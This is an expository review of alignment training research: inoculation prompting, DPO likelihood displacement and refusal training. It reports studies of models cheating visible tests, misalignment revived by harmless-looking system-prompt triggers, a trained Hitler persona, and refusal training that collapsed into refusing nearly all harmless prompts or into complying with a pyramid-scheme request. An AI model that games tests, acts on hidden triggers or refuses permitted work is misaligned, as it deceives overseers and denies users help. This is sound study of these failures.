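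To check that the prompt alone wasn't responsible, Cui and colleagues gave the ordinary models the same labels at test time. They also found that the model trained with labels did about as well as an ordinary model when tested without one. This suggests that it had learned to tell good text from bad, but used the distinction only when prompted for quality. Labels made less difference in SFT, probably because developers had already selected the data carefully. There, they raised average scores by 0.8 to 1.7 points.

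The closest large test on harmful text uses comments instead of tokens. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) kept harmful documents in the data and inserted short reflections, averaging 53 tokens, that commented on the preceding text in the voice of an assistant with a fixed set of values. They added reflections to all the harmful documents and to a similar amount of harmless text, about 10% of documents in total, so that the assistant's voice would not appear only beside harmful material.

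They then pretrained models with 3 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens. Models trained with reflections resisted jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around safety training) better than ordinary models or models trained without learning from the harmful documents. Adding the reflections near the end of pretraining was enough to improve this resistance, but only models that had them from the start also made safer choices in moral dilemmas unlike anything in the training data. This advantage of starting early grew from about 4 percentage points in a smaller model with less training to 19 points in the larger one.

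These gains shrank when Minder and colleagues used ordinary chat answers in later training instead of answers in the same assistant's voice. Reflections also show the model a good response to a document, in addition to labeling it. None of the five main models was trained on the reflections without the harmful documents, so the benefit could come from the added good text, as in the pretraining experiment with synthetic documents about well-behaved AI systems.

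### When the model copies the warning

A small study from December 2025, *Learning from Negative Examples* (Enkhbayar, 2025), challenges the idea that models learn to avoid content labeled as bad. Enkhbayar fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B on code with security flaws. Some versions of the training data presented the flawed code as correct, some surrounded it with warnings such as "DO NOT USE", and others described the flaws in prose or mentioned them only indirectly. Every version also included clean code. Enkhbayar then asked the fine-tuned models for ordinary functions, such as database queries, that a programmer could write securely or insecurely.

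| Fine-tuning data | Answers with vulnerable code | Answers with warning text |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 16.7% | 0% |
| Vulnerable code presented as correct | 83.3% | 0% |
| Vulnerable code with warnings | 76.7% | 100% |
| Prose about the flaws, no code | 33.3% | 12% |
| Indirect mentions | 23.3% | 0% |
| Extra secure code | 10.0% | 0% |

The warnings made no statistically significant difference to how often the model wrote vulnerable code. Telling it to write secure code did not help either. All the rates for vulnerable code are multiples of one thirtieth, so each may be based on as few as 30 answers, and the exact size of the effect is uncertain. Still, a rise from 16.7% to 76.7% is too large to dismiss as noise.

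Enkhbayar's explanation is that the model uses overlapping internal features to describe a flaw and to produce it. He tested this on a different model, Gemma-2-2B, using a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into separate features. One feature linked to running code activated at 150 to 180 when the model wrote vulnerable code, with or without warnings, and below 20 when it wrote safe code. A simple classifier trained on vulnerable code without warnings also recognized all the code with warnings.

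This is weaker evidence than it seems. The model was writing vulnerable code in both cases, so we would expect the features for that code to be active in both. The overlap doesn't show that the model failed to also represent the warning.

The last column of the table suggests a simpler explanation. Every answer from the model trained on warnings included warning text, even though the requests were ordinary. The model seems to have learned to respond to a request for code with a warning followed by bad code. In conditional training, the developer supplies the label and blocks the "bad" token, so the model can't begin an answer with it. Enkhbayar's result shows that a warning inside an answer is a poor substitute for a label the developer controls, but it doesn't rule out that models can learn from labels.

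### Asking for the mistake

In inoculation prompting, the trainer keeps the bad answer in the training data but changes the prompt to request it, then removes that request when the model is put to use. Two groups developed the method at the same time.

Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, illustrated this approach with mathematics answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. GPT-4.1 picked up both habits after ordinary supervised fine-tuning on these answers. When the training prompts included the instruction "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered ordinary prompts in English but still often used capitals.

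Tan and colleagues suggest that the instruction makes the unwanted trait less surprising, so training does less to change the model's general behavior. The SFT gradient pushes less on a token as the token becomes more likely. If the instruction raises the probability of a Spanish opening from 0.02 to 0.95, the push falls from 0.98 to 0.05. The capitals are still unexpected, so the model continues to learn them.

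The same method reduced emergent misalignment. Adding the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" during training on insecure code sharply reduced bad behavior on unrelated questions. A similar instruction that mentioned writing code but not its flaws did not have this effect. The trained model still wrote insecure code when the instruction was absent, so the label limited the spread of bad behavior without removing the behavior in the examples. This is compatible with Enkhbayar's result.

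In other cases, inoculation did reduce the behavior itself. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in a paper also called *Inoculation Prompting*, trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on programming answers that passed the visible test by cheating. When they added an instruction to the training prompts to write code that worked only for that test, the model cheated less and produced more correct solutions once they removed the instruction. With two of the four instructions, the model solved more problems than it had before training, although every training example was a cheat. Unrelated instructions worked much worse.

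The method also worked in three other settings, involving flattery, toxic replies and a misleading pattern in restaurant reviews. It does not require the trainer to sort good examples from bad, because the same instruction can go before all of them. But the wording matters, and "Behave as if the above solution is correct" reduced flattery far more than the same sentence beginning with "Respond". In most cases, the instructions that best elicited the bad behavior before training also worked best as inoculation, with correlations from 0.57 to 0.90.

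That pattern offers another way to reconcile inoculation with Enkhbayar's result. When the prompt tells the model to cheat, a cheating answer is expected, so the model has little left to learn from it. An ordinary request for a database query does not make vulnerable code expected, and a warning in the answer does not change the request. Training therefore makes the whole answer, including the warning, more likely in response to ordinary requests. No one has tested this explanation by moving the same warnings from the answers to the prompts.

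Even when inoculation works, some prompts can still trigger the bad behavior. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) retested GPT-4.1 after inoculated training on insecure code. The model rarely misbehaved without a system prompt, but harmless prompts such as "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI" brought the misalignment back. The same prompts had no such effect on the original model or on one trained on secure code.

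In another test, the training data taught the model to adopt Hitler's identity when prompted to answer in an unusual format. Without inoculation, it called itself Hitler 31% of the time when asked its name in that format. After training with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character", it almost never did so unless a system prompt triggered the behavior. Repeating the training instruction in the system prompt raised the rate to nearly 100%, and even an instruction never to adopt unexpected characters often had the same effect.

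Training on the model's own answers reduced the problem in some models. Dubiński and colleagues used GPT-4.1's own answers to train it to answer trivia questions falsely when instructed to. When they repeated that instruction at test time, 11.6% of its answers to unrelated questions were misaligned, compared with 21.6% after training on another model's answers. Similar and opposite instructions no longer had any effect.

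These triggers matter more when the label is a sentence than when it is a special token. A developer can prevent users from entering a special token, but cannot block every sentence that resembles an instruction used in training. Inoculation therefore suits faults that users rarely request, such as insecure code or flattery. For the novelist's phishing email, the inoculating instruction would be a request for a usable phishing email, which is what a criminal would type. Wichers and colleagues found that two of the six models they tested became more willing to misbehave on request after inoculation.

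## Where the probability goes when an answer is pushed down

On the novelist's prompt, one step of correction, of a penalty or of training on a pair moves the probability to very different places:

| Answer | Before | Correction toward C | Penalty on A | Pair: C over A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: harmful email | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.32 | 0.20 |
| B: same harm, reworded | 0.30 | 0.24 | 0.43 | 0.32 |
| C: safe and useful scene | 0.15 | 0.38 | 0.19 | 0.43 |
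| D: blunt refusal | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.05 |
| A and B together, before rounding | 0.80 | 0.57 | 0.76 | 0.51 |

The penalty lowers A's probability by 0.18, and about three quarters of that goes to B, although B held only 60% of the probability outside A. B was already more likely than C, and its logit rises twice as much, so the softmax widens the gap between them. In a model prone to some harm, the most likely replacement for a harmful answer is often another version of the same answer.

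### The squeeze toward the likeliest answer

Penalizing an answer has stranger effects when the answer is already unlikely. Suppose the trainer wants fewer blunt refusals and takes one step to lower log p for D, the refusal, which has a probability of 0.05. D falls to 0.01, but A, the harmful email, rises from 0.50 to 0.58, while B falls to 0.28 and C to 0.12. A gains twice as much as D loses, and the rest of its gain comes from B and C, which the trainer did not penalize.

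*Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning* (Ren and Sutherland, 2024) calls this the squeezing effect. The paper proves for a simple softmax classifier that pushing one option down always raises the most likely of the other options. Most of the rest tend to fall, and they fall further when the penalized option was already improbable or the model was already confident. Unlikelihood training would largely avoid the problem in this example, because its push on D would be 0.05 instead of 0.95.

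Ren and Sutherland then looked for the effect in small Pythia and Qwen models, which they trained on 5,000 preference pairs. During training, they tracked the log-probabilities of many answers, including paraphrases of the preferred and rejected ones. In SFT, the log-probability of the preferred answer rose steadily from about −130 to −90. DPO widened the gap between the preferred and rejected answers, but it made both less likely, along with every other answer they tracked.

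To find the missing probability, Ren and Sutherland looked at the model's most likely token at each position in the preferred answer. The log-probability of these tokens together rose from −113 to −63 in eight passes through the data, faster than that of the preferred answer had risen during SFT. DPO was adding probability to tokens that were already the most likely. Ren and Sutherland suggest that this is why models sometimes repeat themselves after long DPO training.

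Their remedy is to run SFT on both the preferred and the rejected answers before DPO, so that the rejected answer is no longer improbable when DPO penalizes it. Before DPO, the resulting model was slightly worse than the ordinary one, winning 47% of comparisons judged by ChatGPT. After four passes of DPO, it won 69%, or 60% with Claude as the judge. The method makes most sense when both answers are acceptable and the rejected one is just weaker, because SFT on harmful answers would first teach the model to produce them.

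Correction also has side effects. In the same experiments, SFT on the preferred answer at first made the rejected answer slightly more likely, because the two were similar, and only later made it less likely. SFT also kept raising the probability of good answers to other training questions. Ren and Sutherland suggest this is one reason fine-tuned models sometimes answer one question with facts that belong to another.

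### Why a good answer can fall with a bad one

The four-answer example leaves out a further danger that comes from real answers sharing parameters. Ren and Sutherland describe the effect of a small update as the product of three terms: the push from the loss, the kernel that carries that push to other prompts and answers, and the softmax. Because of the kernel, training a network to read a handwritten 4 also makes it more likely to label a 9 as a 4, since the two look alike. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) uses the same decomposition to measure how training on one prompt shifts the response to a similar one.

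If the probabilities of similar answers move together, lowering the probability of a bad answer can also lower that of a good one. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) define likelihood displacement as a fall in the average log-probability of the preferred answers even though the training loss has improved. This is possible because the loss rewards only a wider gap between preferred and rejected answers. Displacement is benign if the probability goes to answers as good as the preferred one, such as the same refusal in other words. Razin and colleagues call it catastrophic if the probability goes to something much worse.

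They also show that squeezing alone cannot explain why the preferred answer becomes less likely. In the simple setting that Ren and Sutherland analyzed, where the network's internal description of the prompt stays fixed, the upward push on the preferred answer always outweighs the squeeze, so its probability never falls. In real training, that description also changes.

That description is a list of numbers called the hidden embedding, which the network computes from the text so far. Each token in the vocabulary has its own list of the same length, its unembedding. To get a token's logit, the model multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. A step on a pair of single-token answers moves the hidden embedding in the direction

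(unembedding of the preferred token) − (unembedding of the rejected token)

and every token whose unembedding points the same way gains.

Suppose a trainer wants the model to answer "No" rather than "Never", and one entry in the lists happens to track agreement. "Yes" has +1 there, "No" has −1 and the more emphatic "Never" has −2. The difference between the preferred and rejected tokens is −1 − (−2) = +1, which points toward agreement. With starting logits of 2, 1 and 0, a step of size 1 along this entry alone gives:

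| Token | Agreement entry | Change in logit | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No (preferred) | −1 | −1 | 67% | 47% |
| Never (rejected) | −2 | −2 | 24% | 6% |
| Yes | +1 | +1 | 9% | 47% |

The lead of "No" over "Never" has grown, so the loss has fallen. But "No" has become less likely, and "Yes" has caught up with it. The table leaves out the step's changes to the unembeddings, which help "No", so a real update could make "No" more or less likely.

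### Preferring "No" to "Never"

Razin and colleagues tested this on three models. Each prompt asked whether the model would say a given statement, and the answer was a single token. After brief SFT, they ran 100 steps of DPO on one prompt at a time, with up to ten runs for each pair of tokens.

| Model | Preferred over rejected | Largest fall in the preferred token | Notable gains with a different meaning |
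|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes over No | 0.96 to 0.27 | None |
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 to 0.01 | Yes |
| Gemma-2B | Yes over No | 0.99 to 0.77 | None |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 to 0.44 | Yes, Yeah |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 to 0.03 | None |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 to 0.39 | Maybe, No, Never |

When the two tokens had opposite meanings, the probability went to harmless variants of the preferred one, such as "yes" without a capital. When they had similar meanings, some of it went to tokens that meant something else. Displacement occurred even with one prompt, one-token answers and an 8-billion-parameter model, although earlier researchers had attributed it to large datasets, long answers or limited model capacity.

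The table gives the largest fall between any two steps, not the change over the whole run, so it makes the effect look more lasting than it was. After 100 steps, the preferred token was among the biggest gainers since the start of DPO in four of the six cases, including Llama's "Sure". The gains for tokens of opposite meaning were also mostly brief or confined to a few runs. In the clearest case, OLMo's "No" over "Never", "Yes" had gained 0.40 on average in all eight stable runs after five steps, but by step 25 the gains had moved to other forms of "no". These tests show that training on a similar pair can push a model toward the opposite answer for a while, so the damage may depend on when training stops.

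### Measuring which pairs are too similar

For longer answers, Razin and colleagues derived a measure of similarity called the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score. Let H(w) be the sum of the hidden embeddings at every position in the preferred answer, and H(l) the same sum for the rejected answer. Then

CHES = H(w) · H(l) − H(w) · H(w)

where the dot means multiplying entry by entry and adding up. The score is high when the rejected answer's embeddings point the same way as the preferred answer's. Their analysis predicts that pairs with high scores cause more displacement.

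To check the prediction, they ranked the pairs in two standard preference datasets by score, took groups of 512 pairs from five points in the ranking and ran DPO on each group separately. On UltraFeedback, the order of the scores matched the order of the displacement exactly. Training on the highest-scoring groups made the preferred answers much less likely, while training on the lowest-scoring groups made them more likely. Neither edit distance, which counts the changes needed to turn one text into the other, nor the similarity of the final hidden embeddings alone predicted displacement.

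The similarity that matters is between the model's representations of the answers, so two answers can share few words and still be too close. One high-scoring pair was two differently worded workout plans. The score also depends on length. Nearly all hidden embeddings in current models point in broadly similar directions, so a long rejected answer adds many positive terms to the score. Razin and colleagues therefore adjusted for length when they used the score to filter data.

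### How refusal training reduced refusals

Their main experiment was meant to make two moderately safe models refuse more harmful requests. Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-2B-IT each wrote two answers to requests from SORRY-Bench, a set of 450 unsafe prompts. A judge model marked each answer as a refusal or not. Refusals ranked above other answers, and a reward model broke ties.

After one pass of DPO on these pairs, Llama's refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4% and Gemma's from 80.5% to 54.8%. The rates fell by similar amounts on prompts not used in training. In one case, Llama wrote an email recruiting retired women into a pyramid scheme after training. It had originally refused that request twice in almost identical words, with one refusal used as the preferred answer and the other as the rejected one.

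The models already refused so often that for more than 70% of the prompts both answers were refusals. Penalizing one refusal lowered the probability of refusals in general, and some of that probability went to compliance. Razin and colleagues also trained separately on the pairs with two refusals and the pairs with none, and in both cases refusals fell about as much as with the full dataset. In both sets, the two answers in each pair were on the same side of the boundary between refusing and complying.

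They tried three remedies:

- Adding an SFT term to the DPO loss, which explicitly raises the preferred answer.
- Replacing the pairs with clearly distinct ones, each made of a refusal and a harmful answer that other models had written and people had labeled.
- Filtering the original pairs to keep the 5% with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores.

| Training | Change in preferred answer's log-probability, Gemma | Same, Llama | Refusal rate |
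|---|---|---|---|
| DPO on the original pairs | −59.2 | −48.1 | Fell sharply |
| DPO with an SFT term | +20.2 | +28.6 | No drop |
| DPO on distinct pairs | +54.6 | +24.9 | No drop |
| DPO on filtered pairs | −45.7 | −27.7 | Rose, by more than with the SFT term |

Filtering raised the refusal rate even though the preferred answers still became much less likely. The probability presumably went to other refusals, so a fall in the preferred answer's probability can be a sign of harm but doesn't prove it. The size of the fall can also mislead, because a single token that drops from 0.5 to 0.0001 lowers an answer's log-probability by 8.5. *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) traces a significant part of displacement to such outlier tokens. Adding its regularization term to DPO kept the preferred answers about as likely as before.

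The filtered set had fewer than 20 pairs, so that comparison changed the amount of data as well as its similarity. Keeping up to 15% of the pairs worked about as well, but keeping more made refusals drop again. These figures don't cover harmless requests, so they don't show whether the remedies made the models refuse too often.

Displacement is not always harmful. Razin and colleagues note that many developers have successfully used DPO to improve general instruction following, where a prompt has many acceptable answers. In mathematics, few answers are correct, so probability that leaves a right answer usually goes to a wrong one. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) lists four earlier papers that found DPO tends to lower scores in mathematics and reasoning.

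### Shared steps in right and wrong solutions

The same problem arises in reinforcement learning with penalties. A model may set up the right equation for a mathematics problem, simplify it correctly and then make one mistake at the end. Penalizing the whole answer also lowers the probability of the earlier steps, which correct solutions need.

Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ResRL*, published in May, start from how updates to a model's final layer interfere. For two tokens, the overlap between their gradients is the product of two similarities, one between the pushes on the logits and one between the hidden embeddings. A token in a wrong solution therefore interferes most with correct solutions when its embedding resembles theirs. ResRL uses this in three steps:

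1. For each problem, take the embeddings of tokens in the model's correct solutions and find the few directions that account for most of their variation.
2. For each token in a wrong solution, measure how much of its embedding lies outside those directions.
3. Apply most of the penalty to tokens with a large remainder and reduce it for tokens that look like parts of a correct solution.

Lin and colleagues compared ResRL with GRPO and with a method from Zhu and colleagues that penalizes wrong answers heavily and gives a small reward for right ones. The table gives average accuracy on six mathematics tests.

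| Model | Before training | GRPO | Heavy penalty on wrong answers | ResRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 33.1 | 35.9 | 47.5 | 48.6 |
| Qwen3-4B | 42.9 | 53.1 | 52.1 | 57.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 45.1 | 56.2 | 61.9 | 64.7 |

ResRL's lead over the heavy penalty ranges from 1.1 to 4.9 points, and on some individual tests the heavy penalty did better. On LiveCodeBench, a programming test, the 4-billion-parameter model averaged 43.2 with ResRL and 32.8 with the heavy penalty. ResRL also adjusts rewards for length, so the selective penalty may not account for the whole difference. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* describes a related score for GRPO that identifies harmful tokens before the update.

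Both approaches assume that the model sometimes finds a correct solution, which shows what to protect from the penalty. For a behavioral boundary, sampled good answers to the same request would serve this purpose. The penalty would then have little effect on wording that the novelist's harmful email shares with the safe scene.

### Three methods on one task

*How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (Yoon, Lim and colleagues, October 2026) is a rare direct comparison of correction, a penalty and preference pairs on the same prompts. The models answered questions such as "What is not the capital of Spain?" Any city except Madrid would be correct, but they often still answered "Madrid". When the eight models could answer the ordinary form of a question, they gave the same answer to the negated form 37% to 71% of the time, and more often when they had been confident in it.

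The task is harmless, but it has the structure of a behavioral boundary. Two requests differ by one word, and an answer that is right for one is wrong for the other. Yoon and colleagues trained Gemma 3-12B-IT on 14,951 negated questions in several ways:

- SFT imitated an alternative, which the researchers drew at random from the answers to other questions of the same kind.
- Unlikelihood training penalized the original answer and offered no alternative.
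- DPO preferred the random alternative to the original answer.

Every method also included a term that kept the model's answers to the ordinary questions close to what they had been. The researchers measured how often the answer changed, how often a changed answer was of the right type (a city, for instance), and how varied the answers were. Multiplying the first two rates gives the share of questions with a different answer of the right type.

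| Training | Answer changed | Changed answers of the right type | Both | Variety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 58% | 100% | 58% | 91% |
| SFT | 97% | 100% | 97% | 8% |
| Unlikelihood | 100% | 54% | 54% | 75% |
| DPO | 100% | 43% | 43% | 74% |
| ALiT, the study's own method | 97% | 100% | 96% | 87% |

Unlikelihood training and DPO nearly eliminated the forbidden answer but made the model slightly less likely to give a suitable one. About half of their new answers were of the wrong type. This is unsurprising for unlikelihood training, since nothing in its loss rewarded naming a city. It is more surprising for DPO, because every preferred answer was of the right type. Likelihood displacement would explain the DPO result, but Yoon and colleagues do not report the probabilities of the preferred answers, so this is only a guess. On five other tests, which the training data did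 not cover, SFT gave a suitable new answer 86% of the time, compared with 52% for both unlikelihood training and DPO and 45% for the original model.

With SFT, the model instead largely learned a stock reply. Its variety score was 8%, meaning that the most common answer within a group of similar questions made up 92% of the model's answers. When the stock reply was the forbidden answer, SFT lowered the rate of changed answers from 34% to 19%. A random alternative is a poor correction because nothing in the question predicts it, so the model may learn to give one answer that is usually safe.

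The study's own method, ALiT, determines where the probability should go without requiring anyone to specify a replacement answer. It compares the original model's logits with and without the negation, then scales up the difference until another answer leads by as much as the original answer did. Suppose "Madrid" has a logit of 6 and "Paris" 3 for the ordinary question, and 5 and 4.5 for the negated one. Multiplying these changes by 2.4 gives "Madrid" 3.6 and "Paris" 6.6, so "Paris" now leads by 3. ALiT trains the model toward the resulting probabilities, so it relies on the original model to identify suitable alternatives.

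Accuracy on the ordinary questions stayed within a point of its starting level under every method, probably because of the term that protected those answers. The comparison covers one model and one setting for each method, and does not include DPO with an added SFT term, the combination that worked for Razin and colleagues.

### How close a pair should be

Likelihood displacement complicates the case for training on near-misses. Hamdan and Yuret found that a model learned more from plausible wrong answers than from unrelated ones, but their method never lowered a wrong answer's probability, so it could not cause displacement. When a near-miss is the rejected answer in a pair, its similarity to the good answer makes it informative, but also means that lowering its probability can lower the good answer's too.

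Answers that are too similar are hard to push apart safely, but choosing very different ones does not fully avoid the problem. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), which studies models that handle images as well as text, attributes the squeezing effect to "easy negatives", bad answers that the model already tells apart from good ones. Pairs with such answers can be too different to be worth pushing further apart. DPO's weight should shrink the push on them, but it often does not shrink it enough.

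The conflict eases if closeness in wording is distinct from closeness in meaning. Edit distance did not predict displacement, and pairs with one refusal and one harmful answer tended to have lower CHES scores than pairs whose answers were of the same type. This favors pairs that share a topic and style but have one safe answer and one harmful one. The novelist's safe scene and harmful email form such a pair, while two slightly different refusals do not. However, the mixed pairs in the refusal experiment probably differed in many other ways too. The experiment did not test true near-misses, in which a minimal edit turns a safe answer into a harmful one.

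The evidence for training on-policy is more mixed than the theory suggests. Ren and Sutherland expect it to help because answers the model has just written are likely ones, and penalizing a likely answer causes less squeezing. But the pairs that ruined Llama's refusals were the model's own answers, and the distinct pairs that worked came from other models. Sampling the same model twice tends to produce two answers of the same kind. A trainer can still benefit from on-policy answers by discarding pairs in which both answers are of the same kind.

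The evidence for adding a correction term is more consistent. It reversed the fall in the preferred answers' probability for both of Razin and colleagues' models, and a small reward for correct answers had a similar stabilizing effect in the mathematics experiments. *ACPO* (2026) gets a related result in vision-language models by applying most of the pressure to the rejected answer, which keeps the preferred answer's probability fairly steady instead of letting it decline as it does under DPO. In the novelist's case, a correction term would also make the reworded harmful answer less likely, which the pair alone does not do.

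## Where refusal training draws the line

A model can avoid every harmful answer by refusing everything, so researchers have to measure how often it refuses harmful prompts and how often it refuses harmless ones. If the two rates rise together, the model may only have become more reluctant to answer, whereas a widening gap between them means it has become better at telling the requests apart.

### Constitutional AI

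Early chat assistants trained on human feedback already refused too much. Anthropic's assistant often met sensitive questions with a stock reply such as "I can't answer that", because the crowdworkers who compared its answers had rewarded evasion. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, set out to train a model that declines harmful requests but explains why, without using any human labels of harm. Their method has five steps:

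1. A model trained only to be helpful answers prompts designed to provoke harmful answers.
2. The same model critiques its answer against one of 16 written principles, the "constitution", and rewrites it. It does this four times, each time with a principle drawn at random.
3. A pretrained model learns from the rewrites through SFT, along with helpful answers to ordinary prompts.
4. The resulting model writes two answers to each harmful prompt, and another model picks the less harmful one according to a principle.
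5. A reward model learns from these choices, and from human choices about helpfulness, and then guides reinforcement learning.

Steps 1 to 3 use correction, and steps 4 and 5 turn preferences into scores. In one example, a user asked how to steal from a grocery store. The first answer recommended taking small items during busy hours, while the rewrite advised against theft and suggested food banks and assistance programs. The first rewrite usually removed most of the harm. Later rewrites raised the harmlessness score further but lowered the helpfulness score.

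Bai and colleagues had crowdworkers compare models in conversation and converted the results into Elo scores, which are also used to rank chess players. SFT on the rewrites made the pretrained model more helpful and more harmless. The resulting model was also more harmless than the helpful-only model, but less harmless than a model trained on human judgments of harm, and less helpful than both. Reinforcement learning then made it significantly more harmless than all of these models, with little loss of helpfulness.

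The ranking partly reflects the crowdworkers' instructions to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless answers, which lowered the older, evasive model's score. With too much reinforcement learning, the model also began to scold users or to tell them "you are valid, valued, and cared for" whatever they had asked. Rewriting the principles to discourage overreaction and training on less confident preference labels both seemed to help.

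The second stage always followed the first, so the experiment does not show what preferences would have achieved without corrections. Both stages also included helpfulness data, which seems to have been essential. In a follow-up, *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI* (2023), a model trained purely on AI feedback, with no helpfulness data, grew steadily less helpful during training.

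### Training on refusals alone

Zbib, Bazzi and Mohanna (2026), in *Arabic Safety Alignment as Selective Refusal*, studied what happens when SFT includes no helpful answers. They fine-tuned five models that can write Arabic and tested them on 10,823 harmless and 1,254 harmful prompts. In each cell below, the first number is the percentage of harmless prompts the model refused, and the second is the percentage of harmful prompts it refused.

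| Model | Before training | Refusals only, 30 steps | Mostly helpful answers, some refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALLaM 7B | 19.4 / 86.2 | 99.9 / 100 | 16.5 / 92.3 |
| Fanar 9B | 28.8 / 74.7 | 96.8 / 100 | 14.0 / 90.0 |
| Llama 3 8B | 10.6 / 79.6 | 100 / 100 | 22.0 / 92.8 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 9.5 / 71.1 | 82.8 / 100 | 22.6 / 92.8 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 8.3 / 69.9 | 85.4 / 99.8 | 18.6 / 92.4 |

ALLaM, Fanar and Llama were refusing more than 80% of harmless prompts within 10 training steps (320 examples), and both Qwen models were within 30 steps (960 examples). The corrections were good answers to harmful prompts, but nothing in the data showed the model which prompts it should not refuse.

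The mixtures in the last column were 95% helpful answers and 5% refusals, except for Fanar, which needed 20% refusals. Training on them widened the gap between the two refusal rates for every model, from 46–69 points to 70–76 points. Four of the models still refused more than 16% of harmless prompts, and three refused far more of them than before training.

For some models, the helpful answers may have done little more than prevent a collapse. After 10 steps on refusals alone, Qwen2.5 7B refused 18.4% of harmless prompts and 92.0% of harmful ones, almost exactly the same as with the mixture, so stopping early would have worked as well. But the mixture clearly taught Fanar something about the boundary between harmless and harmful prompts. After five steps on refusals alone, Fanar refused 46.3% of harmless prompts and 87.5% of harmful ones, both worse than with the mixture.

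The refusal training carried over only partly to Arabizi, which is Arabic written in Latin letters. Zbib and colleagues had a model convert a separate set of test prompts to Arabizi. After training on the mixtures, three of the five models refused fewer than 55% of the harmful prompts in this form. Llama refused 89% of the harmful prompts, but also 57% of the harmless ones.

These rates measure how often models refuse, not how often their answers are harmful. People checked 44 answers that did not effectively refuse a harmful prompt and judged 25 of them harmful. Of the other 19, four steered the user toward something safe, and the rest were muddled, irrelevant or half-refusals.

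### Near-misses in the prompt

Helpful answers to random questions teach a model little about where the line between answering and refusing lies. Consider a request to "explain the steps" for breaking into a locked filing cabinet and stealing documents from an office. If the model only ever sees a refusal to this request, it could learn to refuse because of the theft, the filing cabinet or the phrase "explain the steps". Adding a helpful answer to a request for a soup recipe would not narrow down the reason, but adding one to a request to explain the steps for opening the cabinet legally and retrieving the documents would, because that request shares everything except the harm. The legal request is a near-miss in the sense of Winston's toy blocks, with the small difference now in the request instead of the answer.

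Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, built their training data on this idea. They call the harmless parts of a harmful prompt "refusal triggers" because training associates those parts with refusal too. They isolated the triggers by having GPT-4o remove the harmful intent from each training prompt and keep everything else. They then took a Llama 3 model whose developers had removed its refusals and fine-tuned it only on refusals. The share of these cleaned-up prompts that it refused rose from 3.6% to 100%. It refused looser paraphrases, which shared less with the harmful originals, less often.

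Next, they trained the model on refusals together with harmless examples, which were either about 22,000 general instructions or 248 examples made from the cleaned-up prompts.

| Percentage of prompts | Before training | With 22,000 general examples | With 248 matched examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refused: harmless but look harmful (OR-Bench-Hard) | 16.8 | 99.9 | 59.2 |
| Refused: general questions (Koala) | 5.0 | 57.2 | 21.1 |
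| Refused: database queries | 0.8 | 99.1 | 5.4 |
| Refused: grade-school mathematics | 0 | 95.8 | 1.0 |
| Not refused: harmful (SORRY-Bench) | 85.7 | 1.4 | 8.0 |

The model trained on matched examples did much better on harmless prompts with about one ninetieth of the data, but it was somewhat less safe. When Xue and colleagues loosened the match by dropping a detail from each prompt, the model refused 54.6% of general questions, up from 21.1%, and failed to refuse 3.5% of harmful prompts, down from 8.0%.

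The advantage is probably smaller than it appears in the table, because the general examples performed unusually badly. The model trained on 22,000 ordinary answers refused 96% of grade-school mathematics problems, so it had learned almost nothing from them. In *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, another Llama 3 model trained on 20,000 general examples and 1,000 refusals answered 59% of the OR-Bench prompts. Xue and colleagues' model answered 41% after training with matched examples, though the two studies used different versions of Llama 3 and different refusals.

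*Discern Truth from Falsehood* also presents a different use for near-misses, in which the model learns to distinguish harmful prompts from harmless ones that resemble them before it learns to refuse. In ordinary SFT, the kernel, which measures how much a training step on one prompt affects the model's response to another, stayed high between these two kinds of prompt. Training the model to refuse a harmful prompt therefore also made it more likely to refuse similar harmless ones.

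The proposed remedy is an extra stage called contrastive refinement. A loss pushes apart the model's middle-layer representations of 250 harmless prompts that look harmful and 500 harmful ones. The model is not trained to answer the prompts at this stage. It then goes through the usual SFT on general examples and refusals. For comparison, the researchers also tried adding the same 250 harmless prompts to the SFT data.

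| Model | Measure | Ordinary SFT | Near-misses added to SFT | Contrastive refinement, then SFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | OR-Bench prompts answered | 72% | 69% | 83% |
| | Safe answers to harmful prompts | 72% | 77% | 81% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | OR-Bench prompts answered | 34% | 53% | 71% |
| | Safe answers to harmful prompts | 95% | 95% | 94% |
| Llama 3 8B | OR-Bench prompts answered | 59% | 59% | 85% |
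| | Safe answers to harmful prompts | 93% | 91% | 91% |

On all three models, the extra stage worked better than adding the near-misses to SFT, and safety changed little on the larger two. However, a judge preferred those two models' answers after the extra stage to their answers after ordinary SFT in only about 46% of comparisons, and some of their scores on knowledge tests fell.

One weakness in the design is that the model could have learned to tell harmless prompts from harmful ones by style as well as by harm. The harmless prompts were handwritten for XSTest, while the harmful ones came from a separate collection of conversations. Style alone would probably not explain the gains on OR-Bench, whose prompts were generated by a language model, but pairs matched as closely as those of Xue and colleagues would make a cleaner test.

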